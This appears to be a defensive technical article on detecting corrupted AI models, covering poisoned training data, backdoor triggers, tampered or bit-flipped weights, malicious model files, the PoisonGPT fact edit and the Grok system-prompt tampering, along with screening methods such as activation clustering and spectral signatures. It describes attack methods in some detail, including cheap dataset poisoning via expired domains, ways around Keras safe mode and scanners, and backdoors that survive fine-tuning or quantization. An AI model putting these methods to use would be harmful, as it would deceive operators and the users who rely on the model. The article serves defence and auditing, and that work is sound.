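# Detecting corrupted AI systems: poisoned data, backdoors, tampered weights and accidental faults

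## What a corrupted AI system is and what an examiner can inspect

A corrupted AI system is one whose data, weights, code or settings have been altered, deliberately or by accident, so that it behaves in ways its operator did not choose. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. An attacker may have added false examples to the training data, a contractor may have mislabelled a batch of images, or a failing memory chip may have changed a few weights on a server. The examiner, who may be an engineer, an auditor or a buyer, cannot search the model for a faulty line of code, as they could with ordinary software, because nobody wrote its behaviour down as instructions.

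### How a model acquires its behaviour

Take a classifier that sorts photographs of traffic signs. Its makers collect images and attach a label to each: stop sign, speed-limit sign, warning sign. They feed the images to a neural network, which passes each one through a series of layers. Layer *i* multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights *w*, adds constants *b*, and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

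aᵢ = φ(wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

The values aᵢ are the layer's activations, and a₀ is the image. The last layer produces one probability for each class, and the most probable class is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights and constants step by step to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels across the whole training set. The makers then measure accuracy on a validation set of labelled examples that they kept out of training.

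The training procedure fits the labels it receives, whether or not they are true. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means placing examples in the training data to make the trained model misbehave.

### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

The standard illustration is *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in the three classes above. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each copied sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and added them to the training set. They then trained a standard detection network on the mixture without changing the network's architecture.

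The network learned a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger was the yellow square. Some programmes and papers call a backdoor a "Trojan". On clean photographs, a network trained without poisoned data averaged 90.0% accuracy and the poisoned one 89.3%. The poisoned network classified 90.3% of the stop signs that carried the square as speed-limit signs. The rate was slightly higher when the trigger was a picture of a bomb (94.2%) or a flower (93.7%). The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

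Buyers usually accept a network if its accuracy on the validation set reaches an agreed figure. This network will pass that test because the validation set contains no stickered signs to trigger the backdoor. Even if one validation image in 200 carried the square and the network got every one of them wrong, accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, which is less than the gap between the two networks on clean images.

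The detailed figures showed a trace of the backdoors. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% in the untampered network to 82.9% in the network with the yellow-square trigger and 76.3% in the one with the bomb trigger. But a buyer who outsourced the training has no untampered network to compare with, and low accuracy on one class can have many innocent causes. The network with the flower trigger had an overall average accuracy of 90.2%, slightly higher than the untampered network's.

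An attacker needs a trigger that is rare in normal use, because a common one would spoil ordinary performance and make users suspicious, according to the *TrojAI* programme page of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services. The trigger can be an ordinary object. In IARPA's example, a classifier separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but an attacker has trained it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. For text, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that random words made precise triggers but stood out, while common phrases went unnoticed but could activate the backdoor unintentionally.

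Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs modified to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas an attacker creates a backdoor by choosing a trigger and then having the model learn it.

### Where corruption enters

Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data, but a model passes through many hands before anyone uses it.

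Data collection is the most exposed stage, because developers of large models gather text and images from all over the web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an attacker can exploit this. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. In one experiment, only about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model (see the section on training data). The attacker doesn't always need to control the labels either. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware-analysis platform, where antivirus tools will label it.

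Whoever runs the training can change any part of it. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to alter the learning settings or write weights directly. Vassilev and colleagues add that an attacker could change the source code, including third-party libraries and the random number generator. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in the model's architecture, for instance in an altered activation function. A supplier may therefore provide a clean dataset with a corrupted model.

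Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a new task, carries old corruption forward and can add more. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a counterpart without the backdoor. When they multiplied the weights feeding the backdoor neurons by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones. An attacker can also build a model whose backdoor emerges only after the victim fine-tunes it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an attack, which simulates the victim's fine-tuning in advance and needs no knowledge of the victim's data. Its success rate drops sharply when the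 new task conflicts in meaning with the planted behaviour.

After training, the danger is tampering, which means changing a model's weights, files or settings without authority. An intruder can edit the stored weights or cause a hardware fault that flips individual bits in memory, although causing such a fault requires physical access to the machine or a program running on it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that make models slow or costly to run, explains that filters on incoming requests miss this kind of damage because the requests are normal. Limits outside the model still work, so if a flipped bit prevents a language model from ending its answer, a cap on answer length will cut it off.

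Many operators then convert the model before use, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The rounding changes every weight slightly, and an attacker can exploit those changes. In the attack that *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) examines, the published model passes its checks at full precision but misbehaves after the user quantizes it. The attacker does not need access to the conversion step and only has to guess which common method the user will choose. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tests five backdoor defences at 32, 8 and 4 bits, since a check before deployment is of little use if backdoors survive conversion but the defences stop working. An examiner should therefore ask for the version that the operator actually runs.

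The last stage is serving, when the model answers live requests. The surrounding software matters as much as the weights at this stage. Many applications put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every request to a language model. Someone who rewrites those instructions changes the system's behaviour without altering the weights.

### Accident or attack

Suppose an examiner finds that a sign classifier mistakes stop signs with stickers for speed-limit signs. An attacker could have caused this, but so could an annotator who accidentally mislabeled photographs from a town where the stop signs happen to carry yellow stickers. Reese and colleagues describe a "semantic" backdoor, in which the attacker modifies no images and only mislabels a small share of those that contain some natural feature, such as a red car. An annotator who made the same errors by mistake would produce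 an identical dataset, and identical training would produce an identical model. No test of the data or the model can therefore distinguish the two cases. The examiner has to find out who did what and when from logs, version histories and people. Altered weights raise the same problem, since a bit flipped by a failing chip looks the same as one flipped by an intruder.

Reese and colleagues also found natural Trojans, weaknesses that work like backdoors but that models learned by accident from ordinary training data, without anyone making an error. Their example is a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An outsider who discovers such a shortcut can exploit it just like a planted trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data. One such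 assumption is that the backdoor creates the strongest feature in the data. Detectors of planted triggers rely on assumptions of this kind, so it helps to know which ones a given detector makes.

Intent affects how hard the damage is to detect, because an attacker who plants a backdoor tries to preserve the model's normal performance, and nobody does so in an accident. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning meant simply to wreck a model usually shows up in standard performance figures. A gross accident should show up there too. Damage that affects only a narrow part of the model's behavior is harder to detect, whether it is deliberate or accidental. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes design flaws and other non-adversarial failures, as the security literature generally does, so an examiner who relies on that literature alone will look only for attacks.

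### What the examiner has to work with

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about a system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Examiners can be classified the same way, and most have less knowledge than they would like. Organisations commonly get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the training data, so the TrojAI programme concentrated on inspecting finished models.

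| What the examiner has | Checks it allows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Search for outliers and wrong labels; retraining without suspect items | Changes made during or after training |
| Weights | Weight analysis; trigger inversion; study of activations | Faint signs in large models |
| A reference model | Comparison of weights and answers with the suspect model | Corruption that both models share |
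| Knowledge of the feared behaviour | Targeted tests and searches, with weights or queries | Any behaviour nobody feared |
| Queries only | Accuracy tests; trying out candidate triggers; monitoring of answers | Triggers nobody thinks to try |

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. According to Reese and colleagues, it is quick and works best on small models when reference models (models believed to be clean) are available; in large, complex networks, the statistical signature of a backdoor is harder to distinguish from other patterns in the weights. Preparing references can take a lot of work. One method, which trains a second model to tell clean networks from corrupted ones, needs thousands of specially trained example networks, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes the model show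 a backdoor behaviour. It needs far more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach in their trials, especially on larger models.

Activations can also reveal a backdoor. In the American sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual features) that fired only when the sticker was present. They already knew about the sticker, so they could compare images with and without it.

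An examiner who knows which behaviour to look for can have much less to search. A classifier of the ten handwritten digits can mistake one digit for another in 90 ways, and Gu and colleagues planted a working backdoor for each. An examiner who worries only that a 1 may be read as a 7 has to check one of these possibilities instead of all 90. The possible misbehaviours of a language model can't be listed this way, because neither they nor the model's inputs fall into a countable set of classes.

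### Measuring an attack and a detector

A detector may sort training examples, whole models or single inputs, and a rate measured on one kind of item cannot be used as the rate for another.

- Attack success rate: the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. If a network classifies 903 of 1,000 stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, the rate is 90.3%.
- Detection rate: the share of corrupted items that a test flags. A test that flags 45 of 50 corrupted models has a rate of 90%.
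- False positive rate: the share of clean items that a test wrongly flags. If the same test also flags 19 of 950 clean models, the rate is 2%.
- AUROC: the probability that a detector scores a random corrupted item above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. If three corrupted models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the corrupted model comes out ahead in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83.

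A test with a low false positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms if few models are corrupted. In the example above, 45 of the test's 64 alarms are correct. If only five models in a thousand were corrupted, the same test would raise about 20 false alarms for every four or five true ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a different weakness. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold changes, so AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that no one would use. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 may miss most corrupted models at a threshold that flags only one clean model in a thousand. An examiner who has to clear thousands of files needs to know the detection rate at that threshold.

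## Checking files, signatures and origin

A model arrives as a folder of files containing the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's layers and, for a language model, a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes. An examiner can check all of these before loading the model. This takes little effort and no knowledge of machine learning, so it comes first.

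### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces 256 bits, which tools print as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single bit changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. The examiner computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one the publisher announced. If they match, the examiner has exactly the file that the publisher hashed.

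The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the announced hash. An intruder who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash listed beside it, so the examiner should get the hash from another source, such as the purchase contract or the organisation's own records. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026), guidance issued jointly with security agencies from seven other countries, recommends a registry of the model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. A mismatch needs explaining, but the cause may be innocent, such as an interrupted download, a new release or a conversion to another format.

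### Verifying a signature

A digital signature ties a hash to whoever published it. The publisher holds a private key and gives out a matching public key. A signing program computes the signature from the hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the key belongs to the publisher the examiner has in mind, so the examiner needs to know whose key to expect.

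Models are awkward to sign because they consist of many files, some of them very large. If the publisher signed each file separately, users would have to collect and check a pile of signatures and could end up with files from different versions. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends one signature over a manifest, a list of all the files with their hashes. Verification then takes three steps:

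1. Check that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the expected signer.
2. Compute the hash of each file on disk again.
3. Compare each result with the manifest, and reject the model if any file differs.

The verifier should also be wary of files that the manifest doesn't list, because someone may have added a script after signing.

The manifest has to cover the tokenizer and the configuration because both affect behaviour. Suppose a bank's model answers "approve" or "refuse". Someone who swaps those two entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary can reverse the printed answers, and the weights will still match their hash.

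The Coalition for Secure AI advises users to verify the model right after download and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk, since someone could alter the files in between. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* also tells users to check the verification tool itself by comparing the hash of its installation package with a known value, in case they have installed an impostor with a similar name.

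In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) turned this approach into a standard, OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signature is stored in a separate file, so it works with any model format. Publishers can sign with ordinary keys, company certificates or Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate to a signer who logs in with an existing account. With Sigstore, publishers don't have to guard a long-lived key, which a thief could use to sign malicious files. Sigstore can also record each signing in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.

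Adoption of model signing is still patchy. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists IBM and Cohere as adopters too. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for Google's model hub Kaggle that signs each model during upload under the uploader's account. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July interview, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, said the work with Kaggle was under way and that loading software such as PyTorch might later add automatic checks. Ordinary software is a discouraging precedent, since Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) report that surveys found both the adoption and the quality of its signatures low. An examiner will often find no signature, which is not evidence of tampering but leaves only the hashes to check.

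### Scanning for code that runs on loading

Loading a model file can run malicious code on the user's computer, even if the model itself works correctly. Many PyTorch models are saved with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is in effect a small program that rebuilds the saved objects, and its instructions can import a function by name and call it. An attacker only has to add a call to a function that runs system commands. The command then runs while the model is loading, before it processes any input.

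Safer formats store less in the file. A safetensors file, for example, holds the names and shapes of the weight arrays followed by the raw numbers, so the loader has nothing to execute. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library in 2023, according to the references in *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files safely. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats that the main machine-learning frameworks recommend. The table adds safetensors to that comparison.

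| Format | What it holds | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, loaded without restrictions | Whole model as Python objects | Yes, by design |
| Pickle, loaded in PyTorch's weights-only mode | Weights | The loader restricts what it will rebuild |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Computation graph and weights | Yes, by design |
| Keras archive in "safe mode" | Description of the layers, and weights | The mode should prevent it, but researchers got around it |
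| ONNX | Graph of predefined operations, and weights | Unlikely |
| safetensors | Weights | No |

To run a model, the user needs the code that defines the network as well as the weights. If that code comes from the same unknown source as the weights, the risk returns.

Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two tools advertised as loading models safely. Each flaw let an attacker run any code. Both tools describe the model in JSON, a plain text format that many people assume is harmless. In one attack on Keras, the description named Python's function for running system commands as a layer of the network. Keras checked only that the name belonged to a function, then called it. After the developers limited imports to trusted modules, the researchers used Keras's own internal functions to switch off safe mode. They also found that Keras silently ignored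 the safe-mode setting for files in its older format. Google's security team declined to fix this flaw and said it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary, but the Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3. The examiner therefore needs to know the loading software's version as well as the file format.

Attackers do upload such files. Digregorio and colleagues cite research that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face, a public hub with more than 2.1 million models. They also cite Protect AI, a company that scans the hub, which had reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. That count includes findings that were only suspicious, so it is a poor measure of the number of attacks. Ratna Security lists a 2026 InfoWorld report about a malicious model on Hugging Face that was disguised as an OpenAI release and reached 244,000 downloads.

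Digregorio and colleagues examined five hubs and found that only Hugging Face documented any scanning of uploads. Its pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and compares them with lists of permitted and forbidden patterns. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are never complete, so an attacker can look for a dangerous function that nobody has listed. Digregorio and colleagues showed that files exploiting the new flaws they had found could pass Hugging Face's scanners. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, and it makes sense to load an unfamiliar model first on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data.

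### PoisonGPT

Scanners look for code that attacks the computer, and a model can do harm without any. In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, in *PoisonGPT*, demonstrated this with GPT-J-6B, an open-weight language model from the research group EleutherAI. They used a published editing method called ROME, which changes a single fact by adding a small correction to one weight matrix *W*:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

The vector *v* makes the correction act strongly when the model processes the chosen subject and hardly at all otherwise, while *u* moves the output towards the new fact. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon but answered other questions normally. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original model's by 0.1 percentage points.

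Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name. After they made the experiment public, Hugging Face disabled the repository and they moved the model to their company's account. On Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* page, the hub's scanner labels an edited weight file "Safe", which is correct as far as executable code goes. A bot later added a copy in the safer safetensors format, and the page marks that upload "verified", the hub's label for uploads with a valid signature. Neither the format nor the signature removed or revealed the false fact in the model.

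Comparing the files' hashes with those of EleutherAI's originals would have exposed the edit. Requiring EleutherAI's signature would have exposed it too, because the edited weights would no longer have matched the signed manifest. But the impostors could have validly signed their own upload as "EleuterAI". A program that accepts any valid signature would have let the model through, and a person who glanced at the name might have too. The examiner has to fix the expected signer in advance and have the program check that the identity matches exactly. Maruseac mentions that several Hugging Face accounts offer Llama models and that only one belongs to Meta, the models' developer. Security researchers run some of the others to show that a name isn't enough.

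### Bit flips in stored weights

Stored weights can also change through bit flips, in which a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, and the effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. For example, the common 32-bit format stores a weight as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last bit of the fraction gives about 0.50000006, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can swamp every other number in the layer.

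If a bit flips on disk or during copying, the hash check at load time will catch it, since even one changed bit produces a different hash. A checksum such as CRC-32 is faster to compute and also catches every single-bit flip, but an attacker can easily adjust other bits to make the checksum match. Where tampering is a concern, the check should use a cryptographic hash.

Once the program has copied the weights into memory, the hash of the file no longer protects them. Servers often use error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits with each block of data. The usual design repairs one flipped bit per block and detects two, but several flips in the same block can escape it. The operator can add a check in software:

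1. Load the verified file, and convert the weights if the system requires it.
2. Compute a hash for each layer as it now stands in memory, and keep the hashes where an intruder can't change them.
3. Recompute the hashes at intervals, and reload any layer that no longer matches.

The hashes have to be computed from the copy in memory because conversion changes the numbers, so they would no longer match the hash in the publisher's manifest. Each check takes time because the program must read every weight. A flipped bit can do damage until the next check, so the interval should depend on how much harm a few minutes of wrong answers could do. OpenSSF reports that Intel and Purdue University are working on integrity checks for models on graphics processors. None of these checks detects a chip that calculates wrongly from correct weights, a fault that can also spoil training (see the section on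 accidental faults).

### Changes that leave the weights alone

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One question, from a baseball podcast, was about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented the company's review process, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout ‘White Genocide’* noted that the person's identity remained unknown.

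All of this rests on xAI's own account. If it is right, every hash and signature on Grok's weights would have been valid throughout. The operator could have caught the change by signing the approved prompt, as with a model file, and having the server refuse to start with any other. This works only if the people who can edit the prompt don't hold the signing key, because otherwise they could sign their own changes. Other text files that steer a system, such as the instructions an AI agent reads before it starts work, can be protected the same way. OpenSSF plans to extend its standard to these files, which should be easy because the software already treats a model as a collection of files.

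Outsiders have less evidence to work with. xAI has since posted Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), which also mentions a similar incident in February 2025. Anyone can now read the published prompts and see when they change, but can't confirm that the live service uses them.

### A valid signature on a poisoned model

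Suppose the maker of the traffic-sign classifier in the first section had trained it on the images with yellow stickers without noticing them, then signed it. The buyer's hashes would match, the signature would be valid and a scan would find no malicious code, but the network would still misread stop signs with yellow stickers. The signature shows only that nothing has changed since the maker signed, and the backdoor was there before then. New Zealand's NCSC likewise warns that hashes and signatures on datasets don't reveal changes made before publication.

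Signing earlier shortens the period that signatures don't cover. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model from which training later resumed. Signing each checkpoint could have exposed the change, as long as the saboteurs couldn't sign too. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants developers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signatures can't reveal tampering between training and release.

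Developers can also sign statements about which data they used to make a model, which model they started from, how they converted it and how it scored on a test. The Coalition for Secure AI calls these statements claims. A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it, but the claim may be false. If users discover that it is, they know whose claims to distrust in future. Huynh and Hardouin doubted that anyone could check claims about training by repeating it, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to get the same weights, and retraining a large model would often cost too much.

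These records are also hard to keep together. A model that has gone through many conversions could come with dozens of separate signed files, so OpenSSF is working on a single file to hold them all. Its first proposal put one signed statement on each line, but someone could delete a line without anyone noticing.

Even an unverified record helps after an alarm. Maruseac describes a tool called GUAC that collects signed records and can list every model trained on a given dataset. His example is outdated data, but the same search would work for poisoned data. New Zealand's NCSC advises organisations to require an AI bill of materials, a list of the components that went into a system. For the training data, the list should give hashes as well as web addresses, because pages can change between listing and download. Before searching the data for poisoned examples, the examiner can use the hashes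 to confirm that it is the same data the developer recorded.

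## Screening training data for poisoned examples

Even if the hashes match, the data may already have contained poisoned examples when the developer hashed it. Nobody can inspect several hundred million images or documents by hand, so screening has to be automatic. The examiner can look for signs that someone changed the data before the developer downloaded it, or for examples that stand out from the rest.

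### Web pages that change after listing

As the first section mentioned, an attacker can buy web domains listed in a dataset and replace their content. Large image datasets are vulnerable because publishers often release only an index of addresses and captions, since sharing the images would cost too much or raise legal problems. Users may download the images years later, when some of the domains have expired. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured how far an attacker could exploit this delay. The attacker can't change the captions in the index, so they pick addresses whose captions already suit the attack.

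An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues showed that far less is enough by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy and training a model on it. The model misclassified their target image in 60% of attempts. They also bought some expired domains from ten datasets, served nothing harmful there, and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. When they searched two of the datasets for real attacks, they found only a domain dealer who had replaced the images with advertisements.

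Hashes expose this kind of change, as they do for model files. The publisher adds each image's hash to the index, and the user's download program discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets added such hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. An examiner should check that the hashes cover the images themselves, because one release of LAION hashed only the addresses and captions. The download program must also compare the hashes. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but most of the popular download scripts ignored them.

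Rejecting every image whose hash has changed discards a lot of good data, because most changes to web images are routine resizing, cropping or re-encoding by the website. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions dataset of 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same after such edits, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can craft images to fool it. An examiner who needs to keep the mismatched images can narrow down which ones to suspect by checking which domains have changed owners since the dataset's publisher listed them, as Carlini and colleagues did in their search for real attacks.

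Hashes don't help if the poison is already in the publisher's copy. Wikipedia releases snapshots of all its articles twice a month, and many developers train on them. The program that makes the snapshot visits the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. An attacker can vandalise the article just before then. Editors will probably undo the damage soon, but the snapshot will still contain it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way if no one blocked the accounts involved. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Wikipedia also publishes the time of every edit, so an examiner can later find and check the articles whose snapshot version editors reversed within hours.

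For a general crawl of the web, no trusted earlier version exists. The examiner then has to search the examples themselves.

### Activation clustering

Two methods from 2018 still serve as the standard points of comparison. Both begin by training a network on the suspect data, poison included, because the network's activations separate poisoned from clean examples much better than the raw data does. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed these steps:

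1. Train the network on the whole dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label, and compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split the examples with each label into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.

In the poisoned traffic-sign dataset, the images labelled "speed limit" include both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow sticker. The network classifies both as speed-limit signs, but it identifies the first by their own features and the second by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. The two kinds of image therefore produce different activations, which separate them into two groups.

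K-means always produces two groups, even if every example is clean, so the examiner has to decide whether the split indicates poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding. The quickest is to compare the sizes of the groups. A class with 15% poison usually split 15 to 85, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer the examples lie to their own group than to the other. It was less dependable. A class of warning signs scored 0.09 both when it was clean and when 30% of it was poison.

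The most reliable way to check whether a group of examples was poisoned was to retrain the network without that group and then have the new network classify the examples in it. The group's score is *l*/*p*, where *l* is the number of examples that get the label they had in the dataset and *p* is the number that get the most common other label. The new network was not trained on the stickered stop signs, so it classifies most of them as stop signs and the score is close to zero. In the tests, poisoned groups scored at most 0.13 and clean groups at least 3.5. The drawback is that this requires an extra training run.

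With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned images of handwritten digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. For the reviews, Chen and colleagues had added the trigger word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method split the reviews labelled negative into two groups, one much smaller than the other, and the most typical words in the smaller group included the trigger as well as "good" and "fun". An examiner can see at once what is wrong with such a group, although honest labelling mistakes can also form a group (see the section on accidental faults).

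These datasets were small, labelled and heavily poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups no longer separate well if the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the two groups with a score for each example. Let R(xᵢ) be the list of activations for example xᵢ, and let R̂ be the average of these lists over all examples with the same label. Subtracting R̂ from each list centres the data. The examiner stacks the centred lists into a matrix and computes its top singular vector *v*, which is the direction in which the examples vary most. The score of an example is its squared projection onto that direction:

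τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

Suppose the network has only two activations, and the class contains four clean images and one poisoned image. The average is (3, 2). The centred values vary most along the first activation, so *v* = (1, 0).

| Image | Activations | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Clean | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
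| Clean | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Poisoned | (7, 2) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The poisoned image gets the highest score partly because it has pulled *v* towards itself.

The examiner then guesses an upper limit for the number of poisoned examples in a class, removes 1.5 times that many from the top of the ranking, and retrains. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 small photographs in each of ten classes, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In 9 of the 16 runs in their main results, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

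The procedure removes the same number of examples whether or not the data contains poison, so it can clean a dataset but can't show whether anyone poisoned it. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) applied spectral signatures to 50,285 social-media posts about a respiratory virus, which were intended as worked examples for a language model's prompt. With the cut-off set in advance at the top 2%, the filter flagged 873 posts. The paper counts this as a success, but such a cut-off would flag a similar number of posts in a clean collection.

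Tran and colleagues also proved that the filter can separate clean from poisoned examples if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the share of poisoned examples in the class, and σ is the largest standard deviation, in any direction, within either group. The guarantee requires a larger distance as poison becomes rarer, about 11 standard deviations with 5% poison and about 245 with one poisoned example in 10,000. The filter may also work at smaller distances.

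### Newer tests, on images, code and language data

Later researchers have had much less success with both methods. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging Models* (2026) reports a test on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison in which clustering caught no poisoned images and spectral signatures had an AUROC of 0.545, barely above chance. The paper links the failure of clustering to a fixed limit on the size of the smaller group, but does not explain why spectral signatures failed. Comparisons between such results depend on whether the percentage refers to the whole dataset or to one class. If 10% of all the images in CIFAR-10 were poisoned and had the same label, they would make up about half of that class, and both methods assume that poison is a minority.

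Program code is harder to screen than photographs. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested activation clustering on three code models whose training data contained 5% to 20% poison. The poisoned examples had no explicit trigger and left no distinct pattern in the activations. Clustering missed many of them or discarded much clean data, and it raised many false alarms even on clean datasets. The results also depended heavily on the settings, which an examiner would have to choose without knowing which examples were poisoned. Attacks can also succeed with less poison. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack reached a success rate of 100% with 1% poison.

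The first and largest stage of training a language model, called pretraining, uses text without labels, so the examiner can't sort it into classes. Fine-tuning data has more structure, but poisoned examples are often rare in it. *GradSentry* (2026) points out that the older filters compare examples with one another, so they need plenty of data and a reasonable balance between poisoned and clean examples. It proposes scoring each example separately, by computing how the example would change the weights of the model's output layer and measuring how widely that change is spread.

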